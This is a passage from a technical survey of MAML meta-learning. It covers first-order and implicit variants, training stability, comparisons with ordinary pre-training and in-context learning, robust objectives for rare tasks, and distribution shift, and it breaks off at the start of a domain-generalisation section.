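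First-order MAML did worse than exact MAML on 20-way, one-shot Omniglot. Nichol and colleagues report 89.4% accuracy for the first-order version, using the original code, against the published 95.8% for exact MAML. I would not read too much into the size of that gap, because Antoniou and colleagues got only 91.27% when they reran exact MAML, and they cite another group that also had trouble reproducing the published result.

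These guarantees cover how closely training approaches a stationary point of its own objective, but not accuracy on tasks from a different distribution. They also assume a single inner step, whereas Finn and colleagues used five for the 20-way problem. The thesis *Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning* (2021) extends the analysis to several inner steps with nonconvex losses.

### Keeping the second derivatives without the record

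Fallah and colleagues propose a cheap way to recover what first-order MAML leaves out. Let $v$ be the query gradient at the adapted parameters. Exact MAML with one inner step needs $v-\alpha Hv$, and one can estimate $Hv$ from two ordinary gradients at points on either side of $\theta$:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}^{\text{support}}(\theta+\delta v)-\nabla\mathcal{L}^{\text{support}}(\theta-\delta v)}{2\delta}$$

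This is exact for losses as simple as those of the two tasks, so the method settles at 0.2. Fallah and colleagues prove that it has the same convergence guarantee as exact MAML, up to a constant. It doesn't require software that computes second derivatives, but a long inner run would still require a correction for every step.

Implicit MAML, or iMAML, avoids the inner path altogether. Rajeswaran and colleagues change the inner problem so that the adapted parameters are the solution of

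$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}^{\text{support}}(\phi)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\phi-\theta\|^2$$

The second term penalises distance from the start, with strength $\lambda$. At the solution the gradient is zero, so $\nabla\mathcal{L}^{\text{support}}(\phi^*)+\lambda(\phi^*-\theta)=0$. If $\theta$ shifts by $\delta$, the solution has to shift by some $d$ that keeps this equation true, which requires $Hd+\lambda d=\lambda\delta$. Solving for $d$ shows how the solution depends on the start, and the meta-gradient for the task is

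$$g=\Big(I+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}H\Big)^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}^{\text{query}}(\phi^*)$$

with $H$ evaluated at $\phi^*$. How the optimiser got to $\phi^*$ makes no difference. The procedure for each task is:

1. Minimise the penalised support loss with any optimiser, and keep only the result.
2. Compute the query gradient there.
3. Find $g$ with the conjugate gradient method, which solves the linear system by repeated multiplication by $H$, without inverting a matrix. Rajeswaran and colleagues used five iterations.
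4. Average $g$ over the batch of tasks and take an outer step.

iMAML needs at most about twice the memory of computing one inner gradient, however many steps the inner loop takes. On 20-way, one-shot Omniglot, it scored 94.46% with gradient descent in the inner loop and 96.18% with a stronger optimiser. On MiniImagenet, the two versions scored 48.96% and 49.30%, which is indistinguishable from MAML.

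iMAML pays for this with assumptions about the inner problem. The formula holds only at the solution, so stopping early introduces an error. The theory also requires the penalised loss to be bowl-shaped in every direction. A large enough $\lambda$ ensures that, but it also holds the adapted parameters close to the start. And the method trains for a different kind of adaptation. With $\lambda=1$, it settles at 0.39 in the two-task example. That is the right answer for penalised fine-tuning, but a user who takes one plain gradient step would do better from 0.2.

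### Unstable training

Exact MAML can also be hard to train. Antoniou and colleagues compared three runs that differed only in their random seed, and two became erratic. They attribute this to the repeated passes through the network. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by much the same parameters at every layer of every inner step, so the gradient can explode or vanish. Their four-layer network also had no skip connections, which would give the gradient a shorter route.

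One of their remedies is to change the outer objective to a weighted sum of the query losses measured after each inner step, $\sum_j v_j\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{query}}(\theta^{(j)})$, so that each step's parameters get a direct signal. The weights $v_j$ start out equal and shift towards the final step as training goes on. They also use first-order MAML for the first 50 epochs, of 500 iterations each, and exact gradients after that. They saw no exploding or vanishing gradients in those runs, so the approximation can also serve as a warm-up for the exact method.

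Summing the query losses made training much steadier but raised 20-way, one-shot accuracy only from 91.27% to 91.53%, and the first-order warm-up raised it to 92.3%. Learning a separate inner learning rate for each layer and step gave 95.77%, and changing how the network normalises its activations at each step gave 95.35%. All the changes together gave 97.65%. So choices that have little to do with second derivatives can matter as much as the choice between first-order and exact MAML.

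### Towards the scale of language models

More recent work tries to compute exact meta-gradients more efficiently. Standard software computes the products with $H$ by running one backward pass through another and storing the activations of both. Because $H$ is symmetric, multiplying a vector by it from the left gives the same numbers as multiplying from the right. Kemaev and colleagues therefore use forward-mode differentiation for the outer pass, which avoids storing the activations of the inner one. The meta-gradient remains exact, and the change takes a few lines of code. All the open-source meta-learning repositories they checked used the standard method.

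They report more than ten times less memory use and up to 25% less time in modern meta-learning set-ups. This reduces the memory and time needed for each inner step, but memory use still grows with the number of steps because the parameters and optimiser state from along the run take up space. They consider it an open question whether differentiating through the inner run can work for networks with billions of parameters.

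*BROS* (2026) saves memory by restricting the computation to small, randomly chosen subspaces of the parameters, and it corrects for the bias this causes. It leaves the activation memory of large architectures to future work. Its convergence proof covers only stochastic gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it.

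## How well does MAML work, and what does the model learn?

In 2017, Finn and colleagues found that MAML beat ordinary pre-training on every kind of problem where they compared the two. Later work showed that much of MAML's lead on photographs came from weak baselines, and that an image classifier trained with MAML hardly changes outside its last layer when it learns a new task.

### The 2017 results

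Finn and colleagues tested their sine-wave network on new waves with 5, 10 or 20 points. The table gives the mean squared error with five points.

| Starting point | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Joint training on all waves | 2.41 | 2.23 | 2.19 |
| Average of 500 networks, each trained on one wave | 2.91 | 2.72 | 2.71 |

More gradient steps barely helped the other two starting points. When all the data points lay in one half of the input range, the MAML network still predicted the wave in the other half, so it had learned something about the waves' shared shape.

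On Omniglot, given one example of each character, MAML reached 98.7% accuracy with five characters and 95.8% with twenty. Matching networks had scored 98.1% and 93.8%. These gaps are small, and Finn and colleagues could not use the same split of characters as the earlier work. They also tested a network without convolutions, the layers most image networks use. It scored 89.7% on the five-character task, compared with 82.8% for a memory-augmented network of the kind Santoro and colleagues introduced.

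MiniImagenet has 64 classes for training and 24 for testing. MAML used five inner steps in training and ten on each test task. It scored 48.70% (one-shot) and 63.11% (five-shot), compared with 28.86% and 49.79% for the fine-tuning baseline and 43.56% and 60.60% for the best earlier methods. Finn and colleagues took the baseline figures from an earlier paper instead of running the baseline themselves, which became important later.

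In one set of simulated locomotion tasks, a two-legged "cheetah" had to run either forward or backward. With MAML, its average return (the total reward per attempt) was −50.7 before adaptation, 293.2 after one policy update and 315.7 after three. Pre-training one policy on all the locomotion tasks was much less effective, and sometimes worse than starting from random parameters.

### Does the network change when it learns a task?

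Finn and colleagues described MAML's effect in two ways. The first is that the network learns features that suit many tasks, so a new task needs little more than a change to the last layer. The second is that training finds parameters to which the loss is very sensitive, so a small change to them brings a large improvement. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested these as rival hypotheses.

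They divided the network into a head, which is the last layer, and a body, which is everything before it. The body converts an image into features, and the head converts those features into a score for each class. The head has to change for every task because the order of the classes is arbitrary. Its first output may stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next. The hypotheses therefore differ only about the body.

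Raghu and colleagues trained a four-layer network with MAML on MiniImagenet, then froze parts of its body while the network adapted to test tasks. With nothing frozen, its accuracy was 46.9% with one photograph per class and 63.1% with five. With the whole body frozen, accuracy was 46.3% and 61.0%. They concluded that freezing the body had almost no effect. That seems fair for one photograph, but the two-point drop with five is larger than the variation between their runs, so the body probably learns a little when it has more examples.

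They also compared each layer's outputs before and after adaptation, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. This pattern had already appeared a third of the way through training.

If the body hardly changes in the inner loop, the inner loop can skip updating it. Raghu and colleagues called this simplification ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". It adapts only the head, both in training and on new tasks. Their next method, NIL ("no inner loop"), removes the head from a network trained with ANIL and classifies each new image by how similar its features are to those of the support images.

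| Method | What adapts to a new task | Omniglot, 20-way, 1-shot | MiniImagenet, 1-shot | MiniImagenet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Whole network | 93.7% | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| ANIL | Head only | 96.2% | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| NIL | Nothing | 96.7% | 48.0% | 62.2% |

ANIL also ran each training iteration 1.7 times as fast as MAML and adapted 4.1 times as fast. In reinforcement learning, its returns were similar to MAML's or slightly better on navigation and on running at a target speed. On the forward-and-backward cheetah, ANIL scored 363 and MAML scored 170. Finn and colleagues had reported 293 for MAML after a single update, so a poor MAML run may explain part of the difference.

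None of this makes the inner loop useless in training. Write $b$ for the body's parameters and $h$ for the head's. ANIL's inner step changes only the head, to $h' = h-\alpha\nabla_h\mathcal{L}^{\text{support}}(b,h)$, and the outer gradient for the body is

$$\nabla_b\mathcal{L}^{\text{query}}(b,h') - \alpha H_{bh}\,\nabla_h\mathcal{L}^{\text{query}}(b,h')$$

where $H_{bh}$ contains the second derivatives of the support loss with respect to one body parameter and one head parameter. The first term improves the features for a head that has already adapted to the task. The second accounts for the effect of the features on the head's own step, and so favours features from which a head learns well.

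Raghu and colleagues used NIL's similarity rule to compare features from several kinds of training. With one photograph per class, MAML's features scored 48.4%, and features from ordinary classification of all the training classes scored 39.7%. A network with random parameters scored 32.9%. Training on all the tasks at once without a task-specific head scored lowest, at 26.5%, presumably because the arbitrary order of the classes made the tasks contradict one another.

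*BOIL* (2020) does the opposite, freezing the head in the inner loop and adapting only the body, which forces the features to change for each task. According to *Meta-ticket* (2022), BOIL outperforms both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks come from a different dataset. So although MAML learns to reuse features on these benchmarks, feature reuse may not be the best solution elsewhere. MiniImagenet encourages reuse because its test classes come from the same pool of photographs as its training classes. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mainly benchmarks of this kind.

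### Ordinary pre-training with a new last layer

If MAML's main benefit is a good body, other methods may produce one with less computation. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on the training classes, froze its body, and trained a new last layer on each task's support set. They used the same four-layer architecture for this baseline and for first-order MAML. They also trained both with data augmentation, which earlier baselines had lacked. It makes the training photographs more varied through random crops, flips and colour changes.

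| Method on MiniImagenet | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no augmentation | 36.35% | 54.50% |
| Ordinary training, augmentation | 42.11% | 62.53% |
| Ordinary training, augmentation and cosine classifier | 48.24% | 66.43% |
| First-order MAML, augmentation | 46.47% | 62.71% |

With five photographs per class, MAML led the baseline by 13 points in the 2017 figures but leads by only 0.2 points here. It still leads by about four points with one photograph per class, but that lead disappears when the baseline uses a cosine classifier, a last layer that scores each class by the angle between the image's features and a learned vector for the class. Scoring by angle encourages photographs of the same class to have similar features.

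The ranking was the same on a dataset of bird photographs. With five photographs per species, the cosine version scored 79.34%, MAML 75.75% and the plain baseline 64.16%. With deeper networks, the gaps between methods narrowed on the birds, while some meta-learning methods fell behind the plain baseline on MiniImagenet. The plain baseline did best relative to the other methods when the new classes came from a different dataset.

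These results cast some doubt on the poor score that Raghu and colleagues found for ordinary classification. Their five-shot score, 54.4%, is almost the same as the one Chen and colleagues got without augmentation. The two tests classify new images by different rules, so the match may be a coincidence, but a better training recipe might well have closed much of the gap.

In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) made the stronger claim that a good set of features beats all the meta-learning methods they compared. They trained a 12-layer network on all the training classes at once, froze it, and fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the features of each task's support images. This method had an accuracy of 62.02% with one photograph per class and 79.64% with five.

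Their main table lists those scores beside MAML's 48.70% and 63.11%, which come from a much smaller network. With a four-layer network, Tian and colleagues' method scored 55.25% and 71.56%, so about half of its apparent advantage comes from the larger network. It still led MAML by 6.6 and 8.5 points, though its four-layer network had 64 filters per layer and MAML's had 32.

Adapting the body can even lower accuracy when there is only one example per class. Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) found in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* that fine-tuning a network trained in the ordinary way was a strong baseline. Tian and colleagues list this baseline's one-shot accuracy on MiniImagenet as 57.73%, and report 61.1% for the same architecture with the body frozen.

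Tian and colleagues also explain why their simple method works. In these benchmarks, an image belongs to the same class in every task, so they could merge all the small tasks into one large classification problem without contradictory labels. When they trained with a separate head for each task instead, one-shot accuracy fell from 62.02% to 58.53%.

Tasks that contradict one another, such as the sine waves or running forward and backward, can't be merged like this. In 2017, MAML had its clearest advantage over pre-training on these problems. Tian and colleagues accept that MAML may still be the better choice in reinforcement learning, but Gao and Sener found that joint training matched or beat MAML on most of their simulated robot tasks.

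### Fair comparison and task diversity

Poor tuning can hurt either method in these comparisons. Antoniou and colleagues describe MAML as very sensitive to the network's architecture and say that finding good settings for it is arduous. Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, therefore used the same architecture and optimiser for both methods and trained every model until it stopped improving. They compared the methods on 21 few-shot benchmarks to see whether the result depends on how varied a benchmark's tasks are.

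To measure this, they feed each task's images through a fixed, pretrained network, fit its last layer to the task, and record how strongly the predictions depend on each parameter, which gives a vector for each task. The benchmark's diversity coefficient is the average cosine distance between the vectors of two randomly chosen tasks, which is larger when the vectors point in more different directions. MiniImagenet scores 0.119, and Meta-Dataset, which combines many image collections, scores 0.173. Miranda and colleagues set the threshold between low and high diversity at 0.146.

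They measured the difference between the methods as

$$d = \frac{\text{mean accuracy of pre-training} - \text{mean accuracy of MAML}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

and declared a winner if the difference was larger than one percentage point of accuracy, which usually corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.06.

| Benchmarks | Pre-training wins | MAML wins | No difference | Average $d$ where one method won |
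|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.09 |
| High diversity | 6 | 18 | 18 | −0.105 |

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 counts as small, so both averages are tiny. The low-diversity average also combines large differences in opposite directions. Pre-training beat MAML by more than one standard deviation on flowers and textures, but MAML did better by about as much on birds. Diversity can't explain these opposite results, because all three benchmarks are in the low-diversity group.

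MAML's 18 wins on high-diversity benchmarks are weaker evidence than they look, because Miranda and colleagues usually counted each MAML model twice, once after five adaptation steps and once after ten, and 16 of the 42 comparisons come from one dataset with networks of different widths. The diversity measure has also changed since *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (2021), which first made the argument and put MiniImagenet's diversity at zero. The safest conclusion is that ordinary pre-training does not always win, and that nobody has yet shown clearly what determines which method does better. *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (2025) adds that the comparison covers only MAML, the simplest of the meta-learning algorithms.

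*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023) separates a network's training method from its later adaptation method. For a four-layer network with a frozen body and a logistic regression on top, ordinary training scored 58.26% and MAML 55.03%. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the scores were 65.12% and 64.87%, a difference smaller than the error margins of 0.4 points. MAML's starting point gains more from fine-tuning, as it is designed to, but only enough to match ordinary training. Miranda and colleagues concede that ordinary pre-training is also easier to run, because MAML needs more memory.

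### MAML and learning from the prompt

Practice has since moved towards foundation models, large models that developers pre-train on broad data and then fine-tune for many purposes. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that fine-tuning such a model has the same form as adapting a meta-learned model to a new task, but that the pre-training does not simulate this adaptation. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) lists difficulty scaling to deeper networks among MAML's limitations, and cites a variant that starts from a pre-trained network to address this.

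Large language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. This in-context learning competes with MAML on problems with one or five examples. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) treats it as a form of meta-learning. The transformer, the architecture behind these models, trains on many tasks and must then learn a new one from examples in its input.

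The mechanism of in-context learning may also resemble MAML's. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews experiments in which transformers trained on linear regression tasks learned to imitate gradient descent while processing the prompt. On this view, pre-training acts as the outer loop, and the inner loop runs in the network's activations. The direct evidence comes from small regression problems, and another explanation is that the model identifies which of its training tasks the examples belong to. Researchers can also train models specifically to learn in context, as *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) does with a collection of small image datasets.

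In recent controlled comparisons, whether in-context learning or plain fine-tuning does better depends on the test. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave pre-trained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The models generalised more flexibly from the prompt overall, with some exceptions. Fine-tuning improved when its training data also included inferences that the model had drawn in context. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages defined by formal rules, and found that fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same distribution as the examples. In-context learning also varied much more across models.

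Neither study fine-tuned from a starting point produced by MAML, so they leave open whether a large model trained with MAML would learn more from five examples than an ordinary one learns from its prompt. Five examples usually fit in a prompt, which removes much of the practical reason to train a large model with MAML. Fine-tuning has the advantage when there are more examples than the prompt can hold, but MAML's starting point matters less after long training.

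An attempt to build MAML into language-model pre-training had mixed results. *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025) added first-order MAML to the training of four models with between 11 million and 570 million parameters. All four reached the training loss of their ordinary counterparts 1.3 to 1.6 times sooner. Perplexity on other text, a measure of prediction error, improved only for the smallest model, from 787 to 422 after 6,000 steps. For the largest it rose from 50 to 67. These models are small and early in training, so the results are weak evidence about models of current size.

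MAML can still help where data is scarce and the tasks are closely related. *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026) uses it to train models that predict neural responses to stimulation after calibration on a small amount of new data. With a calibration set of size 1,000, MAML explained 39.7% of the variance in the responses, compared with 34.5% for joint pre-training with the same architecture and data. MAML explained more of the variance at every calibration size tested. Its results also varied less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

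## What happens when new tasks differ from the training tasks?

MAML's objective assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. It minimises the average over this distribution of $F_i(\theta)$, the query loss on task $i$ after the inner loop has adapted the model from $\theta$. This average can be low even when the loss on a few rare tasks is very high. A low average also doesn't limit the loss on tasks outside the distribution, so meta-training may not help with them.

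### A good average with bad tasks in it

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) found in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* that the first problem can be severe on Omniglot. They treated each alphabet as one task, with 25 for training and 20 for testing, and drew all the characters in a classification problem from the same alphabet. MAML training sampled each alphabet in proportion to the number of different problems it could produce. With 20 characters per problem, an alphabet of 50 characters comes up about 340 times as often as one of 40.

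With one example per character, MAML averaged 99.2% on the training alphabets when each was weighted by its frequency, but 76.5% when all were weighted equally. On the worst alphabet, it scored 33.9%.

A small example with ten tasks shows what one can do about this. Each task has one parameter and curvature 1, and the inner learning rate is 0.2. The nine common tasks have their minimum at 0, and the one rare task has its minimum at 3. After one inner step from the starting point $\theta$, a task with its minimum at $c$ has loss $0.32(\theta-c)^2$. The table compares the starting points that minimise the mean loss, the mean of the three highest losses, and the single highest loss.

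| What training minimises | Starting point | Loss on each common task | Loss on the rare task | Mean of all ten | Mean of worst three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.03 | 2.33 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Worst three | 1.0 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Worst task | 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The objectives give the rare task a weight of a tenth, a third and a half respectively. Moving from the first starting point to the last cuts the rare task's loss by more than two thirds but multiplies the loss on the common tasks by 25. This is worse overall if the rare task stays rare, but if half of all new tasks are of the rare kind, it lowers the mean loss from 1.18 to 0.72.

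### Minimising the worst task's loss

Collins and colleagues' method, task-robust MAML, minimises the highest loss among the $n$ training tasks. The highest loss is also the highest weighted average that any set of weights can give, so they write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{p}\ \sum_{i=1}^n p_i F_i(\theta)$$

where the weights $p_i$ are at least zero and sum to 1. All the weights start at $1/n$. In each round, the procedure adapts the model to a batch of tasks as usual and takes an outer step on the weighted query losses. It then raises the weights of the sampled tasks in proportion to their losses and rescales the whole set so that it sums to 1 again. Tasks on which the model adapts badly gain influence over the starting point until it serves them better.

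On the Omniglot training alphabets, this raised the worst score from 33.9% to 82.4% but lowered the frequency-weighted score from 99.2% to 92.2%. On the new alphabets, the average score rose from 67.6% to 74.3% and the worst score from 49.7% to 58.4%. The benefit was smaller on five-character problems, where the frequencies are less uneven. The worst score on new alphabets for these problems rose from 82.5% to 85.3%, and the average hardly changed.

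Some of this gain may come from the change in how alphabets were sampled, rather than the change in objective. Task-robust MAML sampled the alphabets equally often, whereas MAML sampled them by size.

Collins and colleagues also prove that if a new task's problems are a mixture of problems from the training tasks, its expected loss is at most the worst training loss plus an allowance for sampling error. This guarantee covers any change in how often the training tasks occur, but not a new kind of task. In the ten-task example, a new task with its minimum at −3 has a loss of 6.48 from the starting point chosen to minimize worst-case loss, compared with 3.48 from the one chosen to minimize mean loss. Likewise, a defender who trains against a fixed list of simulated attacks has no such guarantee against a new kind of attack.

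The worst-case objective is also vulnerable to tasks that no model can learn well. Suppose noisy labels add an unavoidable 3 to the rare task's loss. The starting point that minimises the mean loss stays at 0.3, but the one that minimises the worst-case loss moves to 3, where the loss on the common tasks is 100 times what it is at 0.3.

### Minimising the mean of the worst fraction

A compromise is to minimise the mean loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of tasks, which statisticians call the tail risk or conditional value at risk. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, apply it to MAML with the objective

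$$\min_{\theta,\,\xi}\ \ \xi+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\big[\max(F_i(\theta)-\xi,\,0)\big]$$

For a given $\theta$, the best $\xi$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction $\rho$ of tasks from the rest, and the expression then equals the mean loss of that fraction. In the example, with $\rho=0.3$ and $\theta=1$, the threshold is 0.32. Only the rare task's loss exceeds it, by 0.96, so the expression equals $0.32+0.096/0.3=0.64$, as in the table. With $\rho=1$ the objective is the MAML objective, and as $\rho$ approaches zero it becomes the worst-case objective.

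The threshold depends on $\theta$, so it changes during training. Wang and colleagues therefore alternate between two stages. In the first, they adapt the model to every task in a batch and estimate the threshold from the query losses. In the second, they take an outer step using only the tasks whose loss is at or above the threshold. With ten tasks in a batch and $\rho=0.3$, about three affect the update.

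They tested this on sine waves, using a shift that Collins and colleagues had designed. The training waves came from 95 narrow amplitude bands between 0.1 and 1.05 and five between 4.95 and 5. The test covered all 490 bands from 0.1 to 5, most of which lie between the two training ranges. The table gives the mean squared error after one inner step.

| Method | 5 points, mean | 5 points, worst band | 10 points, mean | 10 points, worst band |
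|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1.02 | 3.89 | 0.66 | 2.57 |
| Task-robust MAML | 1.09 | 2.82 | 0.77 | 1.68 |
| Tail-risk MAML, $\rho=0.3$ | 0.89 | 2.91 | 0.54 | 1.70 |

(Wang and colleagues print 2.28 instead of 2.82 for task-robust MAML, apparently because two digits were swapped.) Tail-risk training came close to the worst-case method on the worst band and had the lowest mean error of the three. It can beat MAML on the mean because the test gives much more weight to large amplitudes than the training set did. Both robust methods also improved the worst result across a range that includes many untrained amplitudes. The guarantee for mixtures does not cover those amplitudes, because a mixture of tasks with amplitudes 1 and 5 never includes a task with amplitude 3.

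The results on images were less consistent. On 20-way, one-shot Omniglot with new alphabets, tail-risk MAML averaged 74.6%, about the same as task-robust MAML. On the worst half of the tasks, which it was trained to improve, it scored 66.4%, lower than task-robust MAML's 68.5%. On MiniImagenet it had the best average and worst-case scores, but on only four test tasks.

One weakness is that the threshold is estimated from a small batch. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this crude estimate can make adaptation less robust, and replaces it with more accurate estimators. The problem is worse when the tail is narrow. According to the bound in the 2023 paper, for $\rho\le 1$, a threshold error of at most $\delta$ can shift the estimated objective by up to $\delta(1+\rho)/\rho$, which is $4.3\delta$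 when $\rho=0.3$ and $21\delta$ when $\rho=0.05$.

### Preparing for shifts of several sizes

In reinforcement learning, an agent facing tasks outside its training distribution may not collect the data it needs to adapt. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot that has learned to find goals quickly within one region. When the goals come from a slightly larger region, the robot keeps exploring in the wrong places and never finds the reward it needs to learn where to go.

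They train a meta-policy, meaning a policy together with its way of adapting, for the worst task distribution within a given distance of the training one:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{q:\,D(p_{\text{train}}\|q)\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim q}\big[\text{Regret}(\pi,\mathcal{T})\big]$$

Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for the task, $D$ measures the distance between distributions, and $\epsilon$ is the largest shift allowed. Unlike task-robust MAML's weights, $q$ can include tasks that were absent from training. A learned generative model creates these tasks by varying the training tasks, so training prepares the agent only for variations that the model can generate.

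A large $\epsilon$ makes the agent slow on familiar tasks, because it must search more widely, and a small one leaves it brittle. Nobody knows the right size in advance, so Ajay and colleagues train several meta-policies, with $\epsilon$ rising from zero, and use Thompson sampling to choose among them after deployment. For each new task, the agent draws one plausible value from its uncertain estimate of how well each meta-policy does, runs the meta-policy with the highest draw, and updates that meta-policy's estimate. Over many tasks, it settles on the best of the set.

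They analyse a simplified problem in which a fraction $\beta$ of the training goals lies outside a small common region. If the test distribution shifts by $\epsilon$ towards the outlying goals, the extra regret from training without robustness can grow in proportion to $\epsilon/\sqrt\beta$. Making the outlying goals 100 times rarer in training therefore increases the extra regret tenfold. Training for too large a shift also adds regret.

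Ajay and colleagues report that the approach works on simulated robots under a wide range of shifts. Their agents adapt through a recurrent network, though, so the results don't test MAML's gradient steps. The selection also assumes that the shift stays fixed and that the agent can try several meta-policies, each on a whole task, so it helps little when a robot gets only one attempt at a single unfamiliar task.

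### Photographs from another collection

Experiments with image classifiers measure more directly how much a shift reduces MAML's performance. In *Data-Centric Meta-Learning for Robust Few-Shot Generalization* (CVPR 2026), Lim, Cha and colleagues trained four-layer networks on MiniImagenet and tested them on images of birds and on CIFAR-FS, a set of very small photographs. Each problem had five classes and five examples per class. The paper also reports scores for networks trained on CIFAR-FS, so readers can estimate how many points are lost by training on MiniImagenet instead.

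| Method | Birds, trained on MiniImagenet | CIFAR-FS, trained on MiniImagenet | CIFAR-FS, trained on CIFAR-FS | Loss from the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 52.70% | 55.82% | 70.10% | 14.3 points |
| ANIL (adapts the head) | 55.82% | 61.45% | 69.87% | 8.4 points |
| BOIL (adapts the body) | 60.92% | 63.28% | 73.61% | 10.3 points |
| GAP (also learns to transform the inner gradient) | 64.88% | 65.27% | 78.53% | 13.3 points |
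| DCML, Lim and colleagues' method | 66.14% | 67.33% | 80.32% | 13.0 points |

Even MAML stays far above the 20% that guessing would give, so much of what it learned does carry over.

DCML adds a learned border of pixels to every image. The inner loop adapts the border and the last layer while the body stays frozen, and the outer loop trains all three. Lim and colleagues, like Baik and colleagues, attribute MAML's weakness to conflicting gradients from different tasks. In their measurements, MAML's task gradients agreed poorly with the meta-gradient, and its parameters moved little from their initial values despite large meta-gradients. With DCML, the gradients agreed better and the parameters moved further.

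This evidence fits their explanation but does not establish it, because they measured the gradients while training on MiniImagenet, not under a shift. DCML also beats GAP when there is no shift. On CIFAR-FS, it leads by 1.8 points after training on CIFAR-FS and by 2.1 points after training on MiniImagenet. DCML mostly improves few-shot classification in general, and most of the drop in accuracy from the shift remains.

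All the baselines in the comparison are meta-learning methods. This is a serious gap because Chen and colleagues had found that an ordinary classifier with a new last layer performed best relative to other methods when the new classes came from a different dataset.

### Earthquake signals under controlled shifts

Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, also tested ordinary training with fine-tuning. Their networks had to decide whether a five-second ground-motion recording contains an earthquake. They built 243 tasks by varying five settings of a seismic simulator, such as the source's shape and the layers of rock, and added real noise with five times the power of each simulated signal. They grouped tasks on which networks learned similar features, kept 102 tasks for testing, and used the other 141 for training and validation.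 A second test set had 35 tasks made from real earthquakes, which differed more from the training tasks than the simulated test tasks did.

The study compared first-order MAML and Reptile with ordinary training on the pooled data, giving all three nearly the same amount of data and up to 20 rounds of fine-tuning. The networks had between 389 and 274,017 parameters, and each test task supplied 1, 5, 10 or 50 examples per class. The study trained 20 copies of the model for every setting to measure how much the results varied.

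The meta-learned models usually adapted faster and overfitted less, and their advantage was clearest with small networks or little data. On the real earthquakes, they matched or beat ordinary training in nearly every setting. On the simulated test tasks, results varied by setting, and the methods performed about equally with large networks and plenty of data. These comparisons use each model's best accuracy during fine-tuning, which a user could not identify without extra labelled data. This probably favours ordinary training, because its accuracy sometimes peaked and then fell.

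Neither approach always beat a new network trained from scratch on the test task. For the real earthquakes, training from scratch was better when the training data were plentiful. However, the network trained from scratch had the advantage of three times as many labelled examples per class as each half of a training task contained. At the largest setting, it received 150 per class, while the other methods fine-tuned on at most 50. A user with many labels for a very unfamiliar task may therefore not need a meta-learned start, but the result does not show that such a start does harm when labels are scarce.

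Myren and colleagues also tested whether more varied training tasks help, by sampling similar tasks less often. Accuracy fell on the simulated test tasks and rose on the real earthquakes. In both cases, accuracy depended on how closely the sampled tasks resembled the test tasks, so variety helped only when it added more relevant tasks. Adaptability extends beyond the training distribution, but how far depends on this resemblance, which is hard to judge beforehand. By their similarity measure, the real earthquakes were only moderately different from the simulated ones, yet the networks adapted to them much more slowly.

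## How can the same structure prepare a model for unseen domains?

The earthquake networks could be fine-tuned on labelled examples from each new task, but domain generalisation does not allow this. A developer trains the model on several domains that share classes, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same seven kinds of object, and then tests it on another domain, such as sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) defines the problem so that training includes no data from the test domain, not even unlabelled images. This can work only if something that identifies the classes stays the same across domains, and nobody can check beforehand that it will also hold in the new one.

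### Holding out a training domain

Li, Yang and colleagues (2018) simulated this problem in *Learning to Generalize* by treating one of the training domains as if it were new. They called the method MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation). If the training domains are photographs, paintings and cartoons, a round of training might go as follows:

1. Set aside the cartoons.
2. Compute $F(\theta)$, the average loss on the photographs and paintings, and take a gradient step on it to get $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla F(\theta)$.
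3. Compute $G(\theta')$, the average loss on the cartoons after that step.
4. Update $\theta$ to reduce both $F(\theta)$ and $G(\theta')$.

The next round can set aside a different domain. The full objective is

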